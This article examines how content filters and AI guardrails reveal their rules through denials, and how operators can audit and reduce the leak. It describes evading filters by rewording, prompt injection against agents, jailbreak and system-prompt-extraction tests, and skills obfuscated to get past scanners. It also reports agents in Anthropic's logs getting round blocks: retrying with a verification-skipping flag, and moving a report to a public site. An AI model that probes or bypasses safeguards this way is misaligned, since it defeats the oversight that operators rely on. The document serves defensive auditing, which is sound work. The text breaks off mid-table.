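# What a content filter reveals when it blocks, and how to stop its denials from teaching evasion

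## How a blocked request teaches its sender

A content filter inspects a text, or an action that a program proposes to take, and allows or blocks it. Companies use content filters to keep confidential material out of outgoing mail, forums use them against spam, and developers now put them around language models. After a block, the sender gets a message or an error code, or notices only that the expected result is missing. An honest sender uses this information to correct the request, while someone trying to get forbidden material through uses it to decide what to reword.

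Some content filters are pattern-based scanners, which search text for particular strings of characters, such as listed keywords or any run of sixteen digits. They often use regular expressions, which are compact formulas for sets of strings. For example, `[Hh]erons?` matches "Heron", "heron" and the plurals of both. Other filters are semantic classifiers, which use a trained model to classify text by meaning, so they can in principle treat two differently worded texts alike.

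A guardrail is a content filter that a developer places around a language model or an agent (a language model that uses tools to act, such as by sending mail or editing files).

### One codename, three replies

Suppose a company has a confidential project codenamed Heron, and a pattern-based scanner blocks outgoing mail that contains the word. An employee writes to a supplier: "The Heron prototype ships in May. Please quote for 400 housings." The scanner blocks the email, and what she learns depends on the message it sends back.

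If the reply is just "blocked", she knows that something about this mail breaks some rule. It could be the codename, the date, the quantity, the supplier's address or the attachment. She can find out which only by sending more mails and taking things out one at a time.

The message "Blocked: confidential project name" saves her most of that work. The date and the quantity probably didn't trigger the block, and the mail contains only one project name. She still doesn't know how the filter recognised it. If a semantic classifier made the decision, replacing the name with a nickname might not get the mail through.

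A sender who sees "Blocked: matched 'Heron'" can infer that the filter is probably a pattern-based scanner, because the message quotes a literal string. She can then write "the bird project", which doesn't contain that string. The supplier has worked on the project for months and will understand her, so the information still leaves the company.

Suppose a colleague in facilities writes to a contractor about the heron that keeps eating the carp in the office pond, and the same pattern blocks her mail. For her, "matched: Heron" is easily the best of the three replies, because she can see that the filter has made a mistake and ask for an exception. The difficulty is that this reply also helps the first employee most. Real systems have more levels of disclosure than these three, and timing can disclose things too.

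### The loop

When the filter blocks the first employee's mail, she infers something about the rule, rewords the mail without losing its meaning, and tries again. Each new result informs her next inference, whether it is a block or a delivery, since a delivered mail reveals a wording that works. A sender who uses earlier responses to change the next attempt in order to defeat the filter is an adaptive attacker. The colleague with the pond goes through the same steps with no bad intent, and after only one or two attempts the filter's operator may be unable to tell the two apart.

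How much revising and resending a blocked request helps the sender depends on how much each denial reveals and how long anyone remembers it. The sender needs only a few attempts if denials reveal a lot, but many if they reveal little, and then it matters a great deal whether the information from each attempt accumulates.

Many filters keep their record of a sender for one session, a single continuous interaction, and may start afresh with the next. But the employee remembers on Tuesday what was blocked on Monday, and she can tell her colleagues. Within a month, the office may be using the name "the bird project" routinely.

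### The padding oracle

Cryptographers encountered this loop long before guardrails existed. They call a system an oracle when its answers to chosen inputs reveal something its operator meant to keep hidden. The classic case is the padding oracle. *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (Serge Vaudenay, 2002) showed how to use one to read encrypted messages without the key.

Many ciphers work on blocks of fixed size, say eight bytes. Messages rarely fill the last block, so the sender pads it: one missing byte becomes a byte of value 1, two missing bytes become two bytes of value 2, and so on. The receiver decrypts, checks that the padding has this form, and in many protocols returns an error if it doesn't. In the widespread scheme called CBC (cipher block chaining), the receiver recovers each plaintext block $x_i$ from the ciphertext blocks $y_i$ and $y_{i-1}$ like this:

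$$x_i = C^{-1}(y_i) \oplus y_{i-1}$$

Here $C^{-1}$ is decryption with the secret key, and $\oplus$ is exclusive or, a bitwise operation that cancels itself when one applies it twice.

An attacker who has intercepted a block $y$ puts a block $r$ of their own in front of it and sends the pair to the server, which computes $C^{-1}(y) \oplus r$ and checks the padding. The padding is almost always wrong, and the server returns an error. The attacker then tries other values for the last byte of $r$. At one of the 256 possible values the error goes away, most likely because the decrypted block now ends in 1. If so, the last byte of $C^{-1}(y)$ is the last byte of $r$ $\oplus$ 1. The attacker then changes the last byte of $r$ so that the decrypted block ends in 2, and varies the byte to its left until the padding "2, 2" passes.

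Each byte takes 128 attempts on average, so an eight-byte block takes 1,024. Combining the eight recovered bytes with the real preceding ciphertext block gives the plaintext.

An eight-byte block has $256^8$ possible values, about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$. The attacker can recover the block in about a thousand attempts, without breaking the cipher, because the one-bit answers let them work out the bytes one at a time.

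Vaudenay's attack closely resembles probing a content filter, except that in his attack the rule is public and the text is secret, while the employee knows her text and has to discover the rule. She needs to learn less than the attacker does, because she can stop at the first wording that passes without learning the rest of the rule. But her rewording has to mean the same thing to the supplier, whereas the attacker's random bytes don't have to mean anything. Vaudenay's count of 1,024 therefore doesn't apply to content filters, but they are still subject to his finding that a bare yes or no, repeated often enough, can reveal enough.

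The early papers also went through the obvious remedies, and these look a lot like the ones that people now propose for content filters.

A receiver that rejects a message by staying silent or ending the session can still reveal something to the sender. Under IPsec, a protocol for securing network traffic, the receiver discards a badly padded message and only logs the error. Vaudenay thought it reasonable to assume that an attacker could get one bit of information even from this silence. TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, aborts the session at a padding error and uses a fresh key for the next one. Vaudenay called this a "bomb oracle" because it either answers or explodes. An attacker trying to learn the last byte of a block therefore gets only one guess, with a 1 in 256 chance of being right.

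*Password Interception in a SSL/TLS Channel* (Canvel, Hiltgen and colleagues, 2003) describes an attack that works even though the server ends the session after an error. An email program sends the same password each time it logs in, so what an attacker learns from one broken session still applies in the next. By then TLS encrypted its error messages, and common implementations gave the same message for bad padding as for a failed authenticity check, but the server's response time still revealed the difference. When the padding was correct, the server went on to verify the whole message and took about 23.6 milliseconds on the test network, compared with 21.6 when the padding was bad.

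Canvel and colleagues used a dictionary of 712,786 eight-letter words to order their guesses, and calculated that 166 sessions gave an even chance of recovering a password, compared with 4,239 for a random block. Outlook Express kept logging in despite the errors, and with five mail folders and a check every minute, it would open 166 sessions in about half an hour. Each session disclosed very little before it ended, but the attack worked because the attacker kept a record of what each one revealed.

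Repairs of this sort had a poor record afterwards. *Lucky Thirteen*, which by its own account followed more than a decade of intensive study, presents attacks on CBC encryption in every implementation that complied with TLS 1.1 or 1.2, and in older ones that included countermeasures against padding oracles. A sounder remedy was already available in 2002. *Side-Channel Attacks on Symmetric Encryption Schemes* (Black and Urtubia, 2002) argued for authenticated encryption, and Vaudenay's proposed fix has the receiver check that a message is genuine before looking at the padding, so a forged message never reaches the padding check. A content filter mostly can't use this remedy, because its job is to judge text written by strangers.

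### Who reads the denial

A guardrail's denial can reach four different recipients, and a message that suits one may be a bad one to send to another.

The honest user, the colleague with the pond, needs to know what to change or whom to ask. If she can't find this out from the reply, she won't send the email about the carp, or she'll send it from her private account, where the company can't see it.

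An outside attacker writes the requests and reads the replies directly. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026), a paper about what a guardrail can safely disclose, calls this the rogue-user setting. Every request in it is harmful by construction, so explaining a block cannot help with a legitimate task. An operator certain of facing such a sender would have no reason to explain anything, but it is hard to be certain.

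Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a mode in which a classifier vets the riskier actions in place of a human. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a denial goes back to the agent as the result of its tool call, with the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach and not try to bypass the block. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and turns to a human. The design relies on the agent learning from denials, so that after a mistaken block it can retry once and continue working.

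Agents sometimes respond to a refusal by looking for a way around it. In one incident from Anthropic's log, a deployment command failed a preliminary check and the agent tried again with a flag that skips verification. In another, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent moved to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but the classifier stopped it. Anthropic calls such behaviour "overeager". Nobody was attacking anything in either case, but an agent that treats a barrier as one more technical problem will still keep retrying after each block, and boredom won't make it stop.

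The last recipient is an attacker who reads what the agent reads and may never send a request openly. In an illustration from Man and colleagues, a user asks an agent to read a notice from the landlord and adjust the rent payment. The attacker has planted a line in the notice that redirects the rent to another account, and the guardrail blocks the payment. Suppose the guardrail's message explains that the recipient of a recurring payment must appear in at least two transaction records. The explanation is meant for the agent, which goes looking for a second record, but the attacker reads it too and forges that record in the next piece of data the agent fetches.

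How much this attacker sees depends on the deployment. Man and colleagues assume a strong attacker, who observes the whole public transcript and can rewrite both the user's messages and the tool results before the agent sees them, as a compromised relay could. Someone who plants text on a web page sees far less, perhaps only whether the money arrived. But even that gives the attacker one bit of information, and an operator generally can't know who has access to the transcript.

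### Counting successes and mistakes

Research on guardrails often uses three measures. The attack success rate is the share of harmful objectives that an attacker achieves despite the defence. Benign utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the system completes when no attacker is present. Utility under attack is the same share while an attacker interferes. *AgentDojo* (2024), a widely used benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the data an agent reads, reports all three. *Kairos* (2026), a recent defence for agents, uses nearly the same definitions, but AgentDojo's utility under attack is slightly stricter because it counts a task only if the attack had no side effects.

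A false block occurs when the filter blocks a legitimate request or action, like the mail about the pond. Anthropic measured a false-block rate of 0.4% on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees. If false blocks occurred independently at that rate, a session with 200 such calls would have about a 55% chance of containing at least one. The false-block rate also measures something different from benign utility, because an agent that recovers from a false block still completes its task.

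A bad filter can still score well on any one of these measures. *CT0* (2026), which introduces a language model for cybersecurity, tested several guards on AgentDojo tasks. A fixed regular-expression guard stopped the attacker in all 64 attacked episodes, but the agent behind it completed only 18 of its 64 legitimate tasks in those episodes, compared with 42 when there was no guard. The test also used just two fixed attacks that never changed in response to a block, so it didn't measure how the guard handles rewording, the main weakness of pattern-based scanners.

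An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. Man and colleagues give the attacker one attempt per scenario on AgentDojo and five on their own benchmark, where one success is enough. An attack with a 20% chance of working on each try has about a 67% chance of working at least once in five independent tries, even if the attacker learns nothing in between. Anything useful the attacker learns from the denials raises that chance further.

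## List everything the sender learns from a block

When a content filter blocks something, the sender can read the block message, the status code, and any response fields that nobody meant to display, and can measure how long the reply took. The filter's operator usually writes the block message and can easily overlook the rest. Auditors find what else is revealed by triggering the filter on purpose and recording everything the sender receives.

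### A test mail and its twin

The tester needs an item the filter is certain to block. API7, which documents a gateway for language models, suggests adding a unique token such as `confidential-codename` to the filter's word list, so that anyone can repeat the test. The company with the Heron project could add an invented codename such as "Quillfeather". Nobody writes that word in real mail, so the test blocks are easy to find in the log, and the tester doesn't have to know the real codenames.

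The known-allowed item is the same mail with "Brackenwhist", an invented word of the same length that isn't on the list. The two mails are otherwise identical, so a consistent difference between the responses comes from the block.

Two more test mails are worth sending. One should break a different rule, for example by including a dummy card number, to show whether a sender can tell the rules apart. The other should fail for an ordinary reason, such as a mistyped address, to show whether a sender can tell a block from a delivery error.

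For each mail the tester records:

- the message text
- the status code, the headers and any redirect
- the category of the violation
- a severity or confidence score
- the name of the rule
- the matched text, including any placeholder or highlighting that marks it
- the response time, over many repetitions in mixed order
- any change in later behaviour, such as a delay on the next mail or a warning on the account

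The tester should take all this from the raw response as well as from the screen.

Web developers have long audited login pages this way, because a page that responds differently to an unknown username than to a wrong password reveals which accounts exist. ZAP, a website security scanner, warns against differences in the error message, page title, page contents, headers and redirection. OWASP's *Testing for user enumeration*, an older guide from a web security organisation, adds response time, and gives an example where a valid username gets a response in 1,000 milliseconds and an invalid one in 80.

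### Five levels of disclosure

| Level | What the sender sees | Reply from the Heron filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No visible sign | The same reply as for an allowed request | "Sent" (but the mail never leaves) |
| 2. Generic block | That the filter blocked the request | "Blocked" |
| 3. Category | The kind of violation | "Blocked: confidential project name" |
| 4. Named rule | Which rule matched | "Blocked by rule `project-codenames`" |
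| 5. Matched text | The words that triggered the rule | "Blocked: matched 'Heron'" |

A filter's level is the highest one a sender can reach by any route, so a generic message with the rule's name in a hidden field counts as level 4. Even level 1 doesn't keep the block secret for long, because the supplier never sends a quote and the employee eventually calls.

Severity and confidence scores don't fit on the scale, but the tester should record them. A sender who sees a score can tell whether a revision brought the text closer to passing, even if the filter still blocks it.

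### Where real products stand

MuleSoft's gateway has a pattern-based scanner that is at level 4 by design. According to MuleSoft's *Regex Prompt Guard Policy*, a blocked request gets status code 403, the line "Request blocked - content matches denied pattern", and a list of the matching patterns by name. The operator picks the names. A name like `rule-17` reveals little, while `heron-codename` effectively raises the denial to level 5. With either name, the sender can infer from the word "pattern" that the filter matches surface form.

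Cloudflare, which filters traffic for websites, lets the operator write the response. One rule in Cloudflare's *Example mitigation rules* blocks prompts about violent crime or hate and returns a message about a topic outside the assistant's scope, which is somewhere between levels 2 and 3. Another rule blocks card and bank account numbers sent from outside the company and returns the code `pii_blocked` ("PII" is personally identifiable information), which is level 3. Its message also advises internal staff to connect to the corporate network and try again. This helps a clerk working from home, but also reveals that the rule makes an exception for some networks. The scale has no level for exceptions, so the tester should note them separately.

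CrowdStrike sells companies a browser extension that checks what employees type into chatbots. Its standard banner reads "Malicious Prompt was detected and blocked", followed by a request ID. "Malicious Prompt" is the name of a broad detector, so this banner is level 3. The ID is a good idea because the user can give it to support staff, who can then find the details without the banner displaying them.

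The operator can turn the banner off, but that doesn't bring the extension down to level 1. ChatGPT keeps a blocked prompt in the chat history with no answer under it, while Claude doesn't add it to the conversation, so you can't learn much about one site by auditing another. CrowdStrike also warns that the chatbot sites can change this behaviour at any time.

The extension can also redact a prompt instead of blocking it. The banner then mentions only that company policy modified some content. But in CrowdStrike's example, a user types "Do you know the Muffin Man?" and the chat history soon reads "Do you know \<PERSON\>". The placeholder marks exactly where the match was, which is level 5. Other filters that mask text can also reveal the match. The one in Cloudera's *Content filters in Guardrails* can replace a matched keyword with three asterisks, and anyone who compares the masked text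 with the original can identify the keyword.

Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted service for OpenAI's models, is at level 3 and also returns severity scores. Microsoft says the error response indicates which category triggered the filter. For hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, the service returns a severity of safe, low, medium or high, and whether it filtered the text, according to Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)*. In the documented example, the filter blocks text of medium or high severity and allows text of low severity. The service also annotates allowed requests, so anyone who can read the annotations learns how close a request came to the threshold without triggering a block.

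Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running language models, can be at level 2 or past level 5, depending on which part of the response the sender gets. As AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains, a block replaces the content with a message that the operator has set in advance. But Bedrock can also return a diagnostic assessment. AWS's *apply_guardrail* documents its format, which for a regular-expression rule includes the rule's name, the matched text and the expression itself. For the Heron filter, the entry would look roughly like this:

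```
"regexes": [{
  "name": "project-codenames",
  "match": "Heron",
  "regex": "[Hh]erons?",
  "action": "BLOCKED"
}]
```

A sender who receives this has nothing left to infer. She can read off which spellings the rule covers without sending another mail.

### How the operator's log reaches the sender

Diagnostic detail belongs in the operator's log, where it helps the operator find false blocks. Redpanda's *Review Blocked Requests*, the manual for a platform that connects agents to data, describes a setup in which the caller sees a message the operator configured, while the operator looks up what happened in the request's trace.

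On Bedrock, the application is partly responsible for keeping the reason for a block separate from the blocked message that the user sees. AWS's *Test your guardrail* describes a request header that switches on a trace, which shows what the guardrail blocked and why. The application receives the trace together with the blocked message, so a careless programmer can pass both on to the user. An auditor should also check whether the application copies headers from the user's request into its own, because a user might then be able to switch the trace on.

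The easiest way for an application to leak the log is to forward raw errors. In a Microsoft tutorial, a small program sends a prompt, catches any exception and prints its message. That's harmless on a developer's own screen, but if the developer copies the code into a public web application, users will see whatever text the filtering service put into the error. According to Microsoft's documentation, one of its services returns a description of the rule that was triggered along with the error.

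Sometimes a setting causes the leak. The gateway from WSO2, a software company, has an option called "Show Guardrail Assessment". When it is on, the sample response gives the caller Bedrock's assessment, including the policy that the request violated. Someone may well turn it on during testing and forget to turn it off.

The fields returned with a carefully worded message can also reveal more than the message does. In Infor's *Use Bedrock Guardrails with the /messages and /prompt endpoints*, the sample response contains the text "Blocked due to policy violation." The response is level 3 because the fields next to that text give the type as `VIOLENCE`, though an operator who looked only at the text might think it was level 2. The fields also show that the filter flagged the input rather than the output.

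Cloudflare notes that its block response goes to the application and not to the end user, and provides sample code that shows the user a fallback message instead. But the sample code is written for a web page, so it runs in the user's own browser. Anyone who opens the browser's developer tools can read the original status code and body. (The fallback message also ends with "Please try rephrasing", which is an odd thing to suggest to everyone the filter blocks.)

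Handling the error on a server that the operator controls fixes all of these leaks. The server logs the full details, then builds a new response that contains only the fields the operator has chosen to send. If the server instead forwards the original response with the sensitive fields deleted, any field the vendor adds later will reach the sender.

### Why identical wording isn't enough

Even if the operator has done all this and every block produces the same sentence, the status code can still vary. Microsoft explains that Azure returns an HTTP 400 error when it blocks a prompt, but when it cuts off the model's answer, it marks the response with `content_filter` as the reason for stopping. A sender who can see this difference knows whether the prompt was blocked or was accepted and only the answer was blocked, and can plan the next attempt accordingly.

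Response time can reveal the same thing. A filter that blocks a prompt before it reaches the model can reply at once, while a filter on the output has to wait for the model to write something. If a pattern-based scanner runs before a semantic classifier, a very fast denial suggests that the scanner blocked the prompt and that rewording it might work.

TLS shows how hard such a gap is to close. After Canvel and colleagues exploited a two-millisecond difference, the designers of TLS 1.1 and 1.2 called for the same error message and essentially equal processing times for bad padding and failed authenticity checks. The receiver therefore had to check authenticity even when a message had bad padding.

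But if the padding is bad, the receiver can't tell where the message ends and the padding begins. The standards recommended treating such a message as if it had no padding. The check then often covers slightly more data than it would if the padding were correct and had been removed, and with certain message sizes it takes slightly longer. The designers knew about this small timing channel, which the standards describe as "not believed to be large enough to be exploitable".

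*Lucky Thirteen* showed in 2013 that attackers could exploit the timing difference. In the basic attack, an attacker on the same local network needed about $2^{23}$ sessions (some 8.4 million) to recover one block of text reliably, and the paper acknowledges that this alone looks like a theoretical threat. Attackers who knew something about the text needed far fewer sessions. If the text used base64, a common encoding with only 64 characters, $2^{19}$ were enough. For a web cookie, with malware in the victim's browser opening the sessions automatically, the estimate was $2^{13}$ sessions per byte, or about 8,000. Another group had independently found practically the same timing difference and dismissed it as "too small to be measured over the network".

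An attacker can detect small timing differences by averaging many response times. The random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements, so if single response times vary by about 20 milliseconds, the average of 400 independent ones has an error of about 1 millisecond. A gap of 5 milliseconds between two kinds of denial would then be easy to detect. Content filters often have far larger gaps, because a trained model takes much longer to run than a regular expression.

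The operator of a content filter has an easier task than the designers of TLS. A level 2 filter already reveals that it has blocked the request, so blocks and deliveries can take different times, as long as all blocks take the same time. The operator can remove most of the difference between blocks by running every check before replying, and the rest by holding each denial until a fixed time has passed, provided that the fixed time is longer than the slowest check.

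Agents need a wider audit, because their actions are visible outside the conversation. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a paper on a defence that controls where an agent's data may flow, gives the example of a program that reads a secret number and fetches a web address that many times. Each request is harmless, but whoever runs the web server can learn the number by counting the requests in the access log. The paper recommends capping such loops or combining the requests into one. A tester can find such leaks only by checking what outside servers receive, both when the filter blocks the agent and when it doesn't.

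*Behind the Refusal* (Hackett and Garraghan, 2026) reports that outsiders can reliably tell a guardrail's block from a refusal by the model itself, so operators also shouldn't count on senders confusing the two.

### When the decision gives the secret away

The colleague in facilities who wrote about the heron in the office pond didn't know that the company had a secret project called Heron. If the filter replies "Blocked: confidential project name", she can look at her mail, find the one word that could be a project name, and work it out. The filter has then disclosed the secret it was meant to protect to someone who wasn't trying to learn it.

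A generic "Blocked" message would make project names take longer to discover, but a sender who suspects that the company names its projects after birds can send one email per bird and see which ones bounce. Rewording the message can't prevent this, because the sender learns from the decision to allow or block.

Database researchers have studied a simple version of this problem. A database answers statistical questions about secret numbers, and an auditing program denies any question whose answer would reveal one of them. Shmatikov's lecture *Query Auditing* gives an example that he credits to Kobbi Nissim. A user asks for the sum of three numbers and gets 15. She then asks for the largest of the three, and the program denies the question.

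The average of the three numbers is 5, so the largest is at least 5. If it were more than 5, say 8, the answer wouldn't reveal any individual number, because any of the three could be the 8. The program would have no reason to deny it. If the largest is exactly 5, all three must be 5, and the answer would reveal everything. The program denies the question only in that case, so the user learns from the denial that

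$$d_1 = d_2 = d_3 = 5.$$

*Denials leak information* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2013) sets out the remedy, called simulatable auditing. The program must decide whether to answer using only the user's questions and the earlier answers, without looking at the secret numbers. The user could then have predicted a denial herself, so she learns nothing about the numbers from it. As a result, the program denies more questions. In the example, it would have to refuse the second question whatever the numbers were, because they might all have been 5.

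A content filter passes this test only if its rules contain nothing secret. A rule against sixteen-digit numbers passes because a sender who knows the rule can predict every block. If the filter blocks confidential codenames, each decision depends on a secret list, so it fails.

Guardrails that check a model's replies for secrets have the same weakness. Suto reports in *Block Means Yes* that a guard that works correctly can still point to the secret through its pattern of blocking and allowing. The safest course is to keep the secret out of the model's reach. Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) give the same advice in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, after getting 296 of 363 models to disclose a secret code that the models had standing instructions to protect.

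A block can reveal what another user has sent. Some filters compare each request with earlier ones from all users to catch an attacker who spreads attempts over several accounts. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) points out that such a filter will reject a request because someone else has already sent a similar one. An attacker can submit a text and watch for a rejection to check whether another user has sent it. A filter that keeps each user's history separate doesn't have this leak, but it also can't catch the attacker with several accounts.

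### The audit of the Heron filter

Suppose the company has heard about "the bird project", has changed its block message to "Blocked by company policy", and believes the filter is now at level 2. A tester sends four mails through the company's webmail: the Quillfeather mail, its twin, one containing a dummy card number, and one that only the semantic classifier blocks. The results below are invented, but each has a counterpart in the products or attacks above.

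| What the tester checked | Result | What a sender can learn | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message text | "Blocked by company policy" for every block | That the filter blocked the mail (level 2) | None |
| Status code | 403 for every block, 200 for the allowed mail | Nothing beyond the message | None |
| Category | Not on screen, but `confidential` in the raw response | The kind of violation (level 3) | Build the response on the server from chosen fields |
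| Severity | None | Nothing | None |
| Rule name | `project-codenames` in the raw response | Which rule matched (level 4) | Same as for the category; keep the name in the log |
| Matched text | The saved draft has \*\*\* in place of "Quillfeather" | The exact word (level 5) | Save the draft as the user wrote it |
| Response time | 40 ms for both pattern rules, 600 ms for the classifier | Whether a pattern-based scanner made the decision | Run all checks first, then reply after a fixed delay |
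| Later behaviour | After five blocks all mail waits ten minutes, until midnight | The limit, and when it resets | Stop resetting the count at midnight |
| Allow and block decisions | Of twenty invented words, the filter blocks only the listed one | Whether any given word is a codename | Flag runs of near-identical mails; choose codenames that reveal nothing about the project |

The draft folder is the most urgent item because any sender can use it to go directly to level 5 without special tools. The last row can't be fully fixed as long as the filter uses a secret list. After the repairs, the tester sends the same mails again, and repeats the test whenever the vendor updates the filter or someone changes the webmail.

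## Find the rules that rewording can satisfy, and replace them where possible

Suppose the company with the Heron filter adds "the bird project" to its word list. The project team starts writing "the tall one", which the filter again misses. The company can add that phrase too, but the team can always think of another.

### Why more patterns don't close the gap

The company's policy is meant to keep outsiders from learning about the project from a mail, but a pattern only describes a set of strings. Let $M$ be the set of mails that the policy forbids and $P$ the set that the patterns match. The filter's misses are the mails in $M$ but not in $P$, and its false blocks are the mails in $P$ but not in $M$. Adding a pattern makes $P$ larger, which may remove some misses but can't remove any false blocks and will usually add a few.

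False blocks add up as a filter gains patterns. If each pattern matches one in a thousand innocent emails, and the matches are independent, a list of 50 patterns blocks about 4.9% of innocent emails.

Pattern matching can't classify every email correctly. If an engineer sends "The bird project is running late" to an outsider who knows the project's nickname, the email discloses confidential information. The facilities department could send the same sentence to the firm putting up nesting boxes without disclosing any. A filter that looks only at the text must treat both emails the same way, so it gets one of them wrong.

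### How to measure the gap

An operator can measure how much a filter's catch rate, the share of forbidden items that it blocks, depends on wording.

1. Collect at least 50 seeds, which are texts or actions that the policy forbids. Take them from past incidents and from people who haven't seen the patterns, because anyone who knows that "Heron" is on the list will write seeds containing "Heron". Keep the seeds that the filter misses.
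2. Have several people or models reword each seed about five times.
3. Ask two people who can't see the filter's verdicts whether each rewording still does what the seed did. For a mail, this means that the intended recipient would understand the same thing. For an agent's action, run both versions in an isolated environment and compare the results. Discard the rewordings that fail and record how many there were.
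4. Send the seeds and rewordings through the filter slowly, so that a rate limit doesn't block them for their number. Send a varied set of harmless texts as well, to measure false blocks.
5. Calculate the catch rate for the seeds and for the rewordings, each with a 95% interval. Then calculate it again for only those rewordings whose seed the filter caught, because these show most directly what rewording does.

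The intervals need some care. Five rewordings of one seed share a subject and often some phrasing, so they are not five independent observations. If each seed has $m$ rewordings, and the filter's verdicts on rewordings of the same seed have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ rewordings carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With five rewordings per seed, 300 rewordings count as 300 if the verdicts are unrelated, but only as 60 if the filter always treats all five alike. A practical way to allow for this is to draw whole seeds at random, with replacement and with all their rewordings, and recalculate the catch rate. After a thousand such draws, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval.

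### Sixty attacks, each reworded five times

In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) ran a test of this kind on small servers that imitate chatbots. One server had a scanner with eight regular expressions. Another had only budget controls, which limit answer length, model choice and requests per second. A third had both, plus some further defences. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reworded 60 attack templates five times each, with instructions to keep the intent and avoid the original's trigger words.

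These are the results for the pattern-based scanner, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Type of attack | Templates blocked | Rewordings blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks and prompt injection | 4 of 20 (8–42%) | 5 of 100 (2–11%) |
| Extracting the system prompt | 2 of 8 (7–59%) | 0 of 40 (0–9%) |
| Three types that the patterns don't address | 0 of 32 | 0 of 160 |
| All | 6 of 60 (5–20%) | 5 of 300 (1–4%) |

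Rewording the templates cut the scanner's overall catch rate from 10% to 2%. The drop is only eight percentage points because the scanner caught so little to begin with. The six templates it originally blocked had 30 rewordings in total, and it blocked at most five of those, since it blocked only five rewordings in the whole test.

The choice of seeds mattered even more than the rewording. In an earlier part of the study, Maiorano used 17 probes that closely resembled the patterns, and the same scanner stopped every jailbreak and every system prompt leak. On the wider set of templates, it blocked only a fifth of the jailbreaks before any rewording. An operator who tests a filter with the attacks its patterns describe can therefore expect a nearly perfect score that is almost useless for predicting how the filter will handle other attacks.

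The rewording model was told to avoid trigger words, which put it in much the same position as an employee who has read "Blocked: matched 'Heron'". Unlike the employee, the model had to guess the words, never saw a denial, and could not try again. Maiorano regards the measured drop as a lower bound on what a determined attacker could cause.

The test may also overstate the drop. Maiorano checked only 15 of the 300 rewordings for meaning. Even if all 15 passed, nearly a fifth of the full set could have lost its harmful intent, and a filter is right to let harmless text through. The intervals also treat the 300 rewordings as independent. In the worst case, they amount to only 60 independent samples, which raises the upper end of the last interval from 4% to about 9%, so that it overlaps with the interval for the templates. The drop is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

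Maiorano claims in the abstract that a budget control "resists the same mutation". But the budget controls blocked none of the templates or rewordings, so there was no blocking for rewording to weaken. In a first run, the servers with budget controls seemed to block 98–100% of requests, but only because the test sent them fast enough to trigger the rate limit.

Maiorano also tested the full set of defences with a real Gemini model and got identical block rates. We can infer little from this about Gemini's own safety training, because the test, like the scanner it was measuring, relied on specific wording. It recognised a refusal by the phrase "cannot help with that", and apparently counted an attack as unblocked if Gemini refused in other words.

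The sample covers only eight simple patterns, one rewording model and servers that mostly echo their input, so it gives no estimate for a commercial filter with thousands of rules.

### Reading a tool's description, or watching the tool

An agent often gets its tools from other people's servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Each server supplies a manifest that lists and describes its tools. A scanner can search the manifest for suspicious text before the agent uses the tools, but an attacker may have written the manifest.

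*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared such a scanner with detectors that examine what happened during a session. The researchers wrote malicious changes into 31 real MCP servers and had an agent use them. The attack demonstrably took effect in 731 sessions. Cisco's manifest scanner caught 116 of these, or 15.9%. One of the researchers' own detectors caught 602 of the 615 that the scanner missed and 115 of the 116 that the scanner caught.

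The detectors in the study use the application's records (such as the manifest and the agent's transcript), a log of system calls, or both. A system call is a program's request to the operating system's kernel, for example to open a file or connect to a network address. A developer can describe a server in any words, but the server can't read a password file and send it away without making system calls. Several of the detectors only count these calls and ignore names, so renaming a file doesn't change their counts.

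The figure of 602 is the best result; each detector caught between 74.8% and 97.9% of the attacks the scanner missed. Rewording only partly explains the scanner's low score. Some attacks injected instructions in wording that its patterns didn't cover, but others changed only the server's code and left the manifest alone, so no manifest scanner could find them. King and colleagues made all the attacks themselves, so the sample shows which kinds of attack each method can detect, but not how common they are on real servers. The detectors also judge a session after it has ended, so an operator who wants to prevent the theft of a password file still needs a rule that acts before the file leaves.

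Watching system calls isn't enough if the rules are too general, because whether an effect is suspicious depends on the task. King and colleagues also tried the default rules of Falco, an open-source tool that raises an alarm on suspicious system calls. At least one rule fired in every session, malicious or harmless. The rules were designed for servers, where starting a command shell or writing a hidden temporary file is unusual, but the agent does both in its ordinary work.

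Some attacks leave little trace in system calls. King and colleagues scored each type of evidence by the probability that a detector using it ranks a random malicious session above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. For attacks that planted a misleading reference in retrieved text, system calls scored 0.70 and the application's records 0.91, because the harm was in the text itself. For attacks that quietly copied credentials into a log, the application's records scored 0.59 on average and system calls 0.98.

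### Skills rewritten to get past a scanner

A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that adds a capability to an agent. *SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tests a skill by running it before anyone installs it. It works out from the skill's description what the skill needs to do, and searches the package for anything that might do more than that. It builds a simulated environment with a decoy, such as a fake credential, and runs the same task four times, with and without the skill and with and without the decoy. It reports a violation only if a harmful effect occurred, occurred only with the skill, and wasn't necessary for the advertised task.

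One skill tested with SkillSentry was described as deleting temporary files only after the user confirmed. A language model that reviewed the package accepted this description. SkillSentry put decoy files in the folder and ran the skill without confirming anything, and the skill deleted the files.

Li and colleagues compared SkillSentry with several scanners that read packages without running them, including Cisco's Skill Scanner, Nvidia's SkillSpector, and Skill Vetter, which has a language model inspect the whole package. They used four published methods of rewriting a malicious skill so that it looks different but does the same harm. The table shows the percentage of malicious skills each scanner caught in an ordinary collection and after each kind of rewriting.

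| Scanner | Ordinary skills | POISE | SkillCloak-Structural | SkillCloak-SFS | VulMask-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, fixed rules | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
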